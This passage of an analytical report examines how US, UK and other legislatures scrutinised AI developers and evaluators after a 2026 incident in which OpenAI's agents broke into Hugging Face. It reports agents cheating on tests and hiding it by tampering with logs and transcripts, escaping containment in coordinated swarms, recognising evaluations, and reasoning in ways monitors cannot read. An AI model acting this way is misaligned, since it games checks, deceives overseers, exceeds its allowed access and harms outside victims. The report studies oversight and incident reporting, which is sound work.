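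Painter's most useful statement was about the agents' motive. He said they had developed ways to cheat on their tests and had then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. According to Liu, he called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of a far more ambitious aim. This is an interpretation of what the agents wrote while they worked, and it differs from OpenAI's explanation that they were looking for answers to the test. No one from OpenAI was present to defend that explanation, so the senators heard only one side of a disagreement that affects which remedies would help.

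Stronger network defences and tougher penalties are the natural responses if the main problem was hacking. But if the hacking grew out of cheating, Congress should also want to know about more ordinary misbehaviour, such as agents faking results, before it leads to a break-in. METR began collecting such cases before the attack. According to METR's summary for donors, its Frontier Risk Report gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour and relied more on real incidents and on cheating in METR's own tests. Its evidence of an industry-wide pattern is therefore hard to dismiss as a product of contrived scenarios.

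### Painter's proposals for anticipating incidents

Painter asked for more public disclosure of what frontier models can do and of incidents involving them (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Cotra's account of her own mistakes is good evidence for this proposal. Before the investigation began, she guessed from OpenAI's first public statement that either a few agents had broken out separately, one agent had created several helpers, or OpenAI had set the agents up to work together. In fact, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had formed large teams. She listed five things she had been very wrong about. If a specialist could misread the event so badly from the company's announcement, senators and their staff had little chance of understanding it.

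METR had already published more detailed proposals after the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to do the following:

- **Track incidents systematically.** OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May, June and early July but did not recognise their significance. A single register, with someone responsible for reading it, might have helped them connect the signs.
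- **Investigate the worst incidents in depth.** METR wants to find root causes, which requires studying how a model acquired a habit as well as what it did on the day.
- **Let independent researchers lead or review these investigations.** The August investigation partly met this standard, but its questions needed OpenAI's approval.
- **Give them broad access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse training data.** The August investigators could do neither.

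The proposal to let outsiders run the models involves a trade-off with safety, because OpenAI had locked away the internal model behind most of the attack as a precaution. Any arrangement for outsiders to run such a model has to be at least as secure as the environment the agents escaped from, and preferably much more secure.

Greater disclosure also carries risks, because a detailed report on a successful attack can teach other attackers, and details of a model's abilities can help competitors. A company can disclose the number and type of incidents with little risk of either, so this is probably the best place for Congress to begin.

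Records of past incidents also have limited value for predicting new ones. METR had documented 44 incidents by May and warned of rogue deployments, yet the scale of the July attack surprised Cotra. Good records should help companies prevent known failures from recurring, but are less likely to help them foresee that a thousand agents will start to cooperate.

### Hobbhahn on testing throughout development

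Hobbhahn spoke about scheming, Apollo's speciality. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), published on the day of the hearing, compares a scheming model to an insider threat because the model would appear to help the organisation using it while working against it.

He told the senators that researchers were already seeing models deceive their overseers, and said of recent incidents, "These are our warning shots." His evidence was first-hand, since Apollo has observed such deception in its own tests, though many of those tests put models in artificial situations. The Hugging Face incident strengthens his case because nobody designed it to provoke deception.

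Hobbhahn relied more on other organisations' results when he argued that capabilities are outpacing alignment (the work of making models do what their developers intend). In a test he cited, Claude made the code for training a small model run three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. He wrote that Claude now leads 26 percent of Anthropic's internal research and development on AI, up from under 1 percent in February. He also cited an unreleased OpenAI model that had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-verified proof.

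These results show very fast progress in capabilities but do not measure progress in alignment, and researchers have no agreed measure of alignment progress to compare them with. The 26 percent figure also depends on what Anthropic counts as leading a piece of research. Hobbhahn's statement that frontier laboratories could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years was a forecast.

He asked Congress to consider four kinds of requirement, as LaCasse reported:

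1. **Embedded evaluations.** Qualified independent researchers would have the same access as employees and would test a model's alignment throughout its development.
2. **Monitoring and control.** Developers would need mechanisms that prevent harmful actions, during training and testing as well as after release.
3. **Readable reasoning.** Developers would preserve a record of each model's reasoning in a form that people can read.
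4. **More predictable training.** Developers would treat the training of AI models like other branches of engineering, in which builders can predict how a product will behave.

The first proposal addresses a weakness in testing models shortly before release. By then a model may behave well because it recognises the tests, and the evaluator has no earlier results for comparison. An embedded evaluator could see whether bad behaviour disappeared gradually as training improved the model, or only when the model learned to detect tests. The evaluator could also examine models that a company uses internally and never releases, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

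Apollo would be an obvious candidate for this work, and it offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, so at least two of the four proposals could bring it business. They may still be good proposals, but the senators should have asked who else supports them. The fourth proposal is more of an aspiration than a rule, since nobody yet knows how to train models to be that predictable.

### Kokotajlo on what METR could not examine

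Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He gave a forecaster's view of where the industry was going and complained sharply about how little outsiders could see of it. He gave no first-hand account of the incident.

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told the senators that OpenAI had let METR examine only one of several incidents and had allowed it just six days on the premises. He compared this to letting investigators at Jurassic Park examine one worker's death but not ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped before and after it. He said there had been multiple rogue swarms, at least one of which had seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure.

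The comparison is factually accurate, because the terms set for Wijk and colleagues excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. It is slightly unfair, because OpenAI had described these events publicly at the Black Hat security conference and in its own report. But the public has only the company's account, which no outside investigator has checked. Painter might have hesitated to make this complaint so bluntly, since METR needs companies to keep inviting it in, but Kokotajlo had no such relationship to protect.

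Much of the rest of Kokotajlo's testimony was forecast. He gave a roughly 50 percent chance that AI companies would automate all of AI research by the end of 2028, and expected them to use swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. People would then resemble the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on AI-written explanations to understand what was happening. As evidence that this had begun, he quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who wrote publicly that he barely looks at raw code any more. The statement is striking because it comes from an insider, but it describes only one person's habits.

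He gave three reasons to expect that developers will find it harder to notice misbehaviour:

- Models increasingly recognise evaluations, so he thought their behaviour in tests would soon be almost no guide to their behaviour in new situations.
- Developers are losing the ability to follow a model's thinking by reading its written reasoning.
- Models are becoming superhuman hackers and may be able to hide the evidence of what they have done.

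The falsified transcripts from July give the third reason some direct support, though the known examples were small and obvious. The claim that such efforts will succeed is still a prediction, but it is reasonable to prepare for it.

The first of Kokotajlo's two recommendations was much greater transparency. According to LaCasse, Kokotajlo wanted Congress to require companies to disclose to third parties their incident logs, the share of computing power they devote to alignment and control research, and information that would help outsiders measure and predict capability improvements. These disclosures would cover the incidents that METR could not examine.

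Second, he recommended that the government make companies move computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested reducing that share to a figure such as 10 percent. The companies could use the rest for safety research and serving customers at lower prices.

A limit on the share of computing power a company uses for AI research would slow the work only temporarily. Once the company's total computing power had grown fivefold, 10 percent of it would equal the half it uses today. Inspectors would also need a definition of AI research that a company could not avoid by relabelling its projects. Kokotajlo proposed a useful way to judge any such policy from outside, by checking whether progress towards automated AI research slows at the two companies.

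### Ohm on liability and Gaudette on critical infrastructure

Ohm's testimony was legal analysis and included no new facts about the incident. He thought victims of AI agents could already use some existing laws, including state rules on negligence and defective products, and federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. But he told Liu that relying on them would produce "a lot of confusing case law", and he preferred clearer legislation.

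Criminal law is harder to apply because hacking offences normally depend on a person's intent. OpenAI's staff did not intend their agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. The agents acknowledged in writing that they were acting outside their task, but the law does not treat an AI agent as a defendant. Ohm suggested that Congress amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, so that people could sue developers and deployers for losses from attacks by AI agents. The Act already allows hacking victims to bring some civil suits, so the amendment would presumably be meant to cover cases in which no person intended to break in.

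He also recommended strict liability, under which an injured person need not prove that the developer was careless. He would apply it where an agent causes death, serious physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. This is a reasonable start because the harms are grave and outsiders would struggle to prove what went wrong inside the company. But the Hugging Face incident would probably not qualify, because it injured nobody and a platform for sharing AI models and code is not obviously critical infrastructure. Hugging Face would still need to rely on the other laws, and a negligence claim would depend on what OpenAI's staff knew when they let the tests continue.

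Gaudette discussed attacks that people carry out with AI's help. He said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial systems, but not necessarily inventing new ways to carry them out. His main example was an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment, then rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

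The example suggests that basic precautions work, but Gaudette said many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff, money and tools to monitor their networks. He wanted Congress to update the law on sharing information about cyberattacks and to give utilities a clearer federal contact during an attack. Dragos sells services to this industry, so it has an interest in greater attention to the problem. In the Monterrey attack, unlike the Hugging Face incident, a person chose the target. Better passwords help against both kinds of attack, but rules on how developers test their own models would do little to stop a human attacker.

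### The exchanges with senators

Hawley spoke mainly about liability. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said, and asked why this ordinary rule should not apply to AI. He argued that agents are products and that people who make them recklessly should be responsible for the damage. He also attacked AI companies for seeking an antitrust exemption as part of a national AI law. In his view, they had admitted that their product was out of control and then asked to write the rules themselves.

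Kokotajlo noted in his testimony that Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", meaning to control how quickly the most advanced models improve. Rivals that agree among themselves to slow down could face antitrust claims, which is one reason they might want an exemption that Hawley would refuse. Kokotajlo wanted the government to intervene, which would avoid this problem, but most of Hawley's Republican colleagues showed little interest in slowing development.

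They cited China as the reason. Rick Scott said repeatedly that "the Chinese Communist Party wants to destroy our way of life" and that the United States had to stay competitive. Joni Ernst warned that China would not pause if America did. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the full committee, shared some of this concern and said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place".

Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, questioned the assumption, doubting that a government which tightly restricts the internet and social media would let rogue agents run loose in its economy. His point about motive is fair, but a government can want to control its AI agents and still fail. Kokotajlo gave another answer in his written recommendations, arguing that slower American progress would slow China's too. None of the five witnesses specialised in Chinese AI policy, so the senators had no expert to challenge their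 positions on China.

Kim was concerned about **unreported incidents**, saying that policymakers did not know the full scale of the problem because companies might never disclose many cases. Ashley Moody, a Republican, asked about transparency and about laws on incident reporting and information sharing. No witness could have given them a reliable total, because METR sees only what companies choose to show it, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had given House Democrats the counts they requested. A mandatory reporting law would help, but it would not cover incidents that a developer had failed to notice, and Anthropic had taken months to notice its own.

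Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, explaining that researchers studying an OpenAI model in 2025 had already seen reasoning that was not entirely in English and that people could not fully understand. When Gallego asked how anyone could monitor such a system, Hobbhahn said researchers had no reliable technical solution. They could train other models to translate the reasoning, but he called this "a very brittle solution".

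Hobbhahn's answer was true of the model he described, but it could easily mislead a listener into thinking that readable reasoning had already disappeared. METR had found in May that the most advanced models still reasoned in ordinary language on hard tasks, and the August investigators had relied on such reasoning. The trend still supports Hobbhahn's concern, since OpenAI had described its newest model as less monitorable than earlier ones. Congress may therefore have limited time to pass a rule preserving readable reasoning while models still produce it.

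The answer would have been more useful with a follow-up question about how much of a typical transcript was unreadable, and in which models. Even so, unlike the discussion of China, Gallego's exchange turned a general recommendation into a claim with a specific date that other researchers can check.

### Altman's absence and the power to compel him

Hawley said Altman had declined his invitation. OpenAI told Roll Call that it received the invitation on Friday, five days before the hearing. The company said it was "deeply engaged with Congress" and had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks.

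Five days, including a weekend, is short notice for the head of a large company, particularly for testimony under oath while a related lawsuit is beginning. That is a good reason to ask for another date, but the statement Roll Call quoted offered neither another date nor another witness. The dozens of private meetings are not an adequate substitute for testimony because they left no public record.

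Without Altman, the hearing had no witness who could answer for OpenAI's decisions. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already written the questions, and TechSpot noted that Blumenthal's covered earlier containment failures and restrictions on the independent investigators. Had Altman attended, the senators could have put Kokotajlo's complaint to him, asked why OpenAI had limited METR to one incident, and asked him to commit under oath to a wider investigation.

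Altman might not have known much about the critical hours. On-call staff saw the June alert and let the test continue, and if asked about their reasoning, he could have honestly said he did not know. An engineer or security manager would probably have been a better witness on those facts. Altman was the right person to ask about priorities, such as how much delay OpenAI would accept to investigate a warning.

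Hawley could not have compelled him to attend on his own authority. The chairs of the full committee and its investigations subcommittee can issue subpoenas without the senior minority member's consent, but that rule does not cover Hawley's disaster management subcommittee. Hawley would have needed Rand Paul, who chairs the full committee, to issue the subpoena. Otherwise, he would most likely have needed either Kim's consent or a majority vote.

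Kim would have had good reason to agree to a subpoena, given his distrust of voluntary commitments. A vote might also have succeeded if the Democrats had supported Hawley, because majorities on Senate subcommittees are usually narrow. Time was the bigger obstacle, because a subpoena has to give a witness a reasonable period to comply, and Altman could have contested one issued on the Friday. Hawley would have done better to send the invitation weeks earlier, with a subpoena in reserve. The threat of a subpoena persuaded Jensen Huang of Nvidia to testify to House members that December.

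### Bills, lawsuits and further hearings

The day before the hearing, Hawley announced that he would introduce a liability bill. Roll Call reported that under the plan, developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, and criminal penalties for hacking would clearly apply to companies or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. LaCasse identified the bill as the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley planned to sponsor with Chris Murphy, a Democrat.

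Krishnan described Hawley as pushing for strict developer liability, but a recklessness rule differs from the strict liability that Ohm recommended. To prove recklessness, a victim generally has to show that the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it. OpenAI says its staff did not understand the earlier warnings, so a victim would need internal messages to prove otherwise.

Blumenthal also urged support for an earlier bill that he and Hawley had sponsored. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme to test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control. This bill would probably improve the evidence available to Congress more than the liability bill would, because testing could find a problem before anyone is harmed, whereas a lawsuit produces evidence afterwards.

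The lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident may produce evidence sooner than either bill. On 29 September, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that it had violated the state's computer-access law. The group is not seeking damages, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If the case survives OpenAI's early objections, the group could demand internal records and question employees under oath. However, the group does not appear to have been a victim of the attack, so it may struggle to show that it has standing to sue.

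The day before the hearing, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, published *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), which called for the government to examine systemic failures with the aim of meaningful regulation. The hearing was a reasonable start, but five witnesses in one afternoon could not replace such an investigation. The missing evidence is mostly documents, and Hawley's deadline for OpenAI to supply its internal communications was the day after the hearing.

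Questions for the record could also fill some of the gaps. Senators could ask Painter how many agents OpenAI launched and Hobbhahn which models had produced unreadable reasoning. Any answers may take a long time to become public. The Senate did not publish the printed record of Altman's May 2023 hearing until 2024.

The New York City Council also took up the subject on 5 October, when former AI researchers warned it about the danger of losing control of AI. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how large the risk was. This may have been honest, since nobody has a reliable way to calculate it. Their answer also suggests that Altman's attendance in Washington would not by itself have produced clear answers, especially to broad questions about the future.

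The next congressional hearing on the subject is due on 10 December, before the House subcommittee that held the June hearing on AI and cybersecurity. It will cover America's readiness for a major incident. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists four witnesses: Rob Lee, chief executive of Dragos; Stacy O'Mara of the security company Armadin; Tatyana Bolton of the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group; and Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the AI industry. The first three come from the cybersecurity industry and should be able to say how well utilities and other companies could withstand an attack. The list includes no frontier developer and neither of the evaluators that testified in September, so members will again have no witness with direct knowledge of what is happening inside the AI companies.

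## The UK Parliament's scrutiny of developers and the AI Security Institute

The UK's main evaluator of frontier models, the AI Security Institute, is part of the government. Ministers answer to Parliament for its work, so members of Parliament (MPs) can routinely question them, the institute's director and other senior officials. Since 2023, MPs have learned a lot this way about government AI policy, but much less about which unreleased models the institute has tested, because developers decide whether to share those models and ministers have often declined to give details.

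### The powers of a select committee

Select committees, small cross-party groups that examine a department or a subject, do most of the questioning. Under Standing Order No. 152, the House of Commons gives its departmental committees the power to send for "persons, papers and records". A committee that wants evidence from a reluctant company can go through five steps:

1. **Invitation.** The committee asks the company to send a witness or documents. Most witnesses come voluntarily.
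2. **Summons.** If the company refuses, the committee can formally order a person to attend or hand over papers. The Serjeant at Arms, an officer of the House, can deliver the order in person.
3. **Report to the House.** A committee cannot punish anyone itself. It has to report the refusal to the full House of Commons, which can send the case to its Committee of Privileges.
4. **Finding of contempt.** The Committee of Privileges investigates, and the House then votes on whether the refusal was a contempt of Parliament, meaning an obstruction of its work.
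5. **Penalty.** The House last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880. In practice, it can only issue a reprimand.

Enforcement is weak because few people believe the House would use the old penalties again. MPs would be both accuser and judge, which would be hard to defend as a fair trial. When the political strategist Dominic Cummings refused to appear before a committee in 2018, the House found him in contempt and formally admonished him the following year. A few months later he became the Prime Minister's chief adviser. Congress, by contrast, can refer a refusal to prosecutors or ask a court to enforce a subpoena. The Committee of Privileges proposed in 2022 that ignoring a summons without a reasonable excuse should become a crime, but this does not appear to have become law.

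A summons also has no force abroad. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook repeatedly declined to appear before the Commons committee investigating disinformation, and the committee could do little to compel him. That November, however, it obtained internal Facebook documents from Ted Kramer, an American app developer who was suing Facebook and had the documents with him on a visit to London. The Serjeant at Arms went to Kramer's hotel, and Kramer handed them over after being warned that he risked a fine or prison. The committee published the documents, although a California court had sealed them.

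A committee would have the most leverage over Google DeepMind, because its headquarters are in London. It could also summon the UK staff of OpenAI or Anthropic, but those staff may have no control over logs in California.

Committees can put witnesses under oath, which makes lying perjury, but they rarely do. Lying to a committee when not under oath is a contempt of Parliament but not a crime, whereas an unsworn lie to Congress can be a crime.

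Parliament has more political leverage over the government's own evaluator, though a committee's formal powers over it are also limited. A committee cannot order a minister to attend, because ministers sit in one of the two Houses. Officials give evidence on their ministers' behalf and under their direction, so the institute's director cannot criticise government policy as freely as METR's president can criticise a developer. If a department refuses to release papers, a committee normally needs a vote of the whole House to obtain them. Such votes can force disclosure, as in December 2018, when the House found ministers in contempt for withholding legal advice on Brexit and the government published the advice the next day.

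### The Commons inquiry of 2022 to 2024

The first major parliamentary inquiry into AI governance began in October 2022, a year before the institute existed. The Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) is the transcript of the inquiry's first session, on 25 January 2023. The witnesses were two Oxford researchers, Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen, followed by representatives of the trade association techUK and the company Jiva.ai. On 22 February, the committee questioned Jen Gennai of Google, Hugh Milward of Microsoft and Adrian Joseph of BT, followed by the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Nigel Shadbolt.

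The committee, soon renamed the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, turned to model testing after the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Leading developers agreed there to work with governments to test models for the most extreme risks before release. Six days after the summit ended, the committee questioned Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, and Emran Mian, a senior official. Mian said the government was wary of relying solely on companies, partly because they had a commercial reason to rush and partly because they would be "marking their own homework".

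When Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, appeared on 13 December, the chair asked whether the government would introduce an AI bill in that session of Parliament. According to the UK Parliament transcript, she said no and cited the "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing" as evidence that the government was acting. The agreement was voluntary, so the government's case depended on the developers keeping to it.

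By April 2024, Politico had reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access to a model before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to do so. Asked in the Commons which models the institute would test before release, Donelan did not confirm any. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote in its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), that the lack of access, "if true", would undermine the institute's mission.

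The committee knew little about whether a government body was able to do the job the government had set it up to do. It had heard from 33 witnesses, including ministers and officials, and received more than 100 written submissions, but it was relying on a news report for this question.

The committee asked the government to disclose:

- which models the institute had tested before release, how it had tested them and what it had found;
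- whether developers had changed their models as a result, and whether any had refused a request to do so;
- which models the institute had been unable to get, and why;
- the names of any developers that had refused access, with their reasons.

The request was well designed because it asked for more than a list of tests, which would show only that the institute was busy. The second item would show whether the institute's work made any difference. The fourth would have given developers a reason to cooperate, because refusal would become public. It could also have discouraged cooperation, since a company not obliged to share its models might prefer to have no relationship with an institute that would name it.

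The committee published its report on 28 May 2024, two days before Parliament dissolved for a general election, so a new Labour government had to respond. It did so on 10 January 2025, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). The government agreed that the UK needed AI-specific legislation and said it would shortly consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). By November 2026 the UK still had no law on frontier AI safety.

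In late 2024 the institute and its US counterpart met part of the request by publishing results from pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reports showed that the two companies had begun to cooperate, but did not include the full list of tests, changes and refusals that the committee wanted.

### Ministers' answers on access to models

MPs and members of the House of Lords repeatedly asked about the AI Security Institute's access to models. In a written answer of 28 October, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had tested over 30 models since November 2023, in voluntary collaboration with developers. That figure includes tests both before and after release, so it doesn't show how many models the institute tested before release.

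In January 2026, an MP asked a more precise question, which was whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The government replied that it "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The models in question were already public, so it is hard to see what harm a yes or no would have done, though there can be good reasons for silence about unannounced models.

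On 25 February, Narayan appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses and had heard from Microsoft and Meta earlier that afternoon. Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block the deployment of an AI system that posed significant risks. Narayan gave one example, legal conditions on automated decision-making, and said that regulators mostly checked compliance after release. When she suggested that the UK had no real system of prior approval, he pointed to the institute, which assesses models before release and helps developers reduce the risks. In the uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), he does not claim that the institute could stop a release.

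Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee and attended as a guest, asked whether the government had completed the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that her committee's predecessor requested in 2023. After several exchanges, Narayan said he had not seen a single review of this kind. She then pointed out that the institute's testers had overcome the safeguards of every system in its December 2025 report, and asked whether the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. Narayan said the institute's access to models before release was "unparalleled globally" and that he had seen no reason for reform, but would keep the matter under review.

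This exchange was more useful than most because Onwurah could ask follow-up questions and Narayan made a factual claim that later events could test. At first they supported him, and the government was evidently willing to comment on particular models when the news was good. According to the official record, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

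Three weeks later Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, told Narayan that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in recent weeks, and asked how the UK could reduce its dependence. Narayan replied by talking about buying enough computer chips, finding more suppliers and building up British strengths (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He did not dispute the delay or say which models it affected.

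The position was worse by September, when OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly not going to let the institute test their new models. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). According to press reports relayed by Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the White House had decided to block British officials from testing advanced American models, but reversed the decision in October. The block may well explain why the companies held back. If so, the institute's access depended on a foreign government as well as on the companies, and neither is answerable to Parliament.

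### Letters and evidence in autumn 2026

The Hugging Face incident made MPs' questions more specific. On 4 September, Onwurah asked Narayan what the incident meant for the UK's approach to AI safety, what reporting requirements existed for such events and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also raised a possible conflict of interest. Clifford, who had spoken for the Prime Minister on the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing a public research funding agency.

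Three days later, Narayan made a written statement to the Commons, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). He told MPs that AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended, in incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and "the AI Security Institute itself". A government evaluator that runs agents can therefore have incidents of its own to explain. Narayan also cited the institute's finding that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, with the most recent models well ahead of that trend.

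Even a public evaluator can be slow to meet legislators. In July, Byrne's committee asked to meet the institute as part of an inquiry into AI and the workforce. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, Byrne (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm the request and then offered a date when MPs would be away. He demanded a reply within eight days and, unlike a senator writing to OpenAI, could copy his complaint to a minister responsible for the organisation, Narayan.

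Byrne had less success in finding out what the government planned to do. In reply to another of his letters, Narayan (2026) wrote on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and enclosed a newspaper article of his own.

By then the government had reorganised its departments, and Byrne's committee had become the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. On 22 September it published letters to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta about a hearing on 13 October. Koopman (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow*, called this a summons, but the companies had only been invited, according to the committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). The committee proposed to ask whether testing before release should be a legal requirement and whether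 companies would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents.

All four companies sent someone. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels, an hour apart:

| Time | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| 2 pm | Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project; Aengus Lynch, an AI researcher; Steven Adler of Guidelight AI Standards; Geoffrey Irving of Resolution |
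| 3 pm | Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic; Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI; Owen Larter of Google DeepMind; Rob Sherman of Meta |
| 4 pm | De Zoete of the institute, with senior officials from the Cabinet Office and the business department |

This arrangement was better than the Senate's two weeks earlier, when Kokotajlo criticised OpenAI with nobody from the company there to answer. The committee put the first panel's evidence to the companies straight away, and could then ask the institute about their answers. The committee also gave three weeks' notice, far more than Josh Hawley had given OpenAI, which probably helped.

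The committee also accepted policy executives rather than chief executives or engineers. Duff Gordon and Lord Booth-Smith led their companies' policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. They could state their companies' positions on regulation but were unlikely to know first-hand how staff had handled an incident. Lord Booth-Smith's attendance had to be voluntary, because a Commons committee cannot order a member of the House of Lords to appear.

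Some of the testimony was striking but hard to use because a committee can't check it. *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reports that one former OpenAI researcher told MPs about an Anthropic employee who estimated a five per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity. This was a second-hand account of one person's estimate.

The officials' evidence was probably more useful in practice. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said afterwards that they had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". This is Byrne's account of what they said, but it is consistent with Narayan's letter of three weeks before. Twenty-one months had passed since the government promised that it would soon consult on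 binding rules.

### The committee's report of November 2026

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report from the inquiry, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The committee praised the institute's work as invaluable but identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. Four of them directly affect what Parliament can find out: the UK has no statutory power to obtain models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, no mandatory incident reporting and too little protection for whistleblowers.

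The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Earlier inquiries had paid the least attention to the last of these. Even with perfect access, the institute can only advise. It has said since its founding that it is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for release decisions.

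In February, Narayan defended the voluntary system by arguing that the institute already had better access than anyone else. That was a reasonable argument at the time, and there is a real risk that legal demands would make companies share less. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew louder. But the events of the summer and autumn weaken Narayan's argument considerably, because the institute was losing access and had no right to it.

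A statutory power would not fully solve the problem either. The committee acknowledged that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in the UK, but a developer could then release it there later or not at all. A British law also could not easily force an American company to share a model if the White House had told it not to. The committee plans to take evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes the UK can secure during its presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027.

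By convention, the government replies to a committee's report within two months. The committee has also said it will keep the inquiry open, track its recommendations and return to unanswered questions. This follow-up could matter because the 2024 inquiry ended when Parliament was dissolved, before anyone had answered its questions about access.

### The European Parliament and the Australian Senate

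The European Parliament has less power to investigate companies than either Congress or the House of Commons. Under the EU treaties, its inquiry committees can investigate only alleged breaches of EU law and failures in how public bodies apply it. They can invite private witnesses but cannot compel them to attend or punish them for refusing. The Parliament has sought stronger powers since 2012, but the EU's other institutions have not agreed. Its main practical sanction is to bar a company's lobbyists from its buildings, as it did to Amazon in 2024 after the company declined to attend hearings on working conditions in its warehouses.

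| | House of Commons committee | Congressional committee | European Parliament inquiry committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it order a company to give evidence? | Yes, within the UK | Yes | No |
| What happens after a refusal? | Usually a reprimand at most | Possible prosecution or court order | Possible loss of lobbyists' passes |

EU law partly makes up for this weakness. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and monitor serious incidents, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces those rules. Members of the European Parliament can question the Commission about what it has learned. The Act gives them no new power over OpenAI, but the Commission has legal powers that the UK's institute lacks.

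A committee can get an admission from a developer with a well-phrased question, even without an evaluator. In September 2024, an Australian Senate committee on AI asked Meta's global privacy director, Melinda Claybaugh, whether the company had used Australians' posts from as far back as 2007 to train its AI. She at first rejected the suggestion. Senator David Shoebridge then put it to her that Meta had taken every public photo and text posted on Facebook or Instagram since 2007 unless the user had chosen to make it private, and she agreed. The question succeeded because Claybaugh knew the answer and Shoebridge understood how the privacy settings worked. Few legislators know enough about a developer's unreleased models to ask about them as precisely.

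## Who checks the evaluators

Legislators who rely on METR or Apollo Research for evidence about AI companies have good reason to ask who funds those organisations, what they sell and what they have agreed not to publish, but they have seldom asked. The best-documented attempt in Congress, a letter from December 2023, was about groups that might receive government money, not about any evaluator's past work.

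### The letter to NIST

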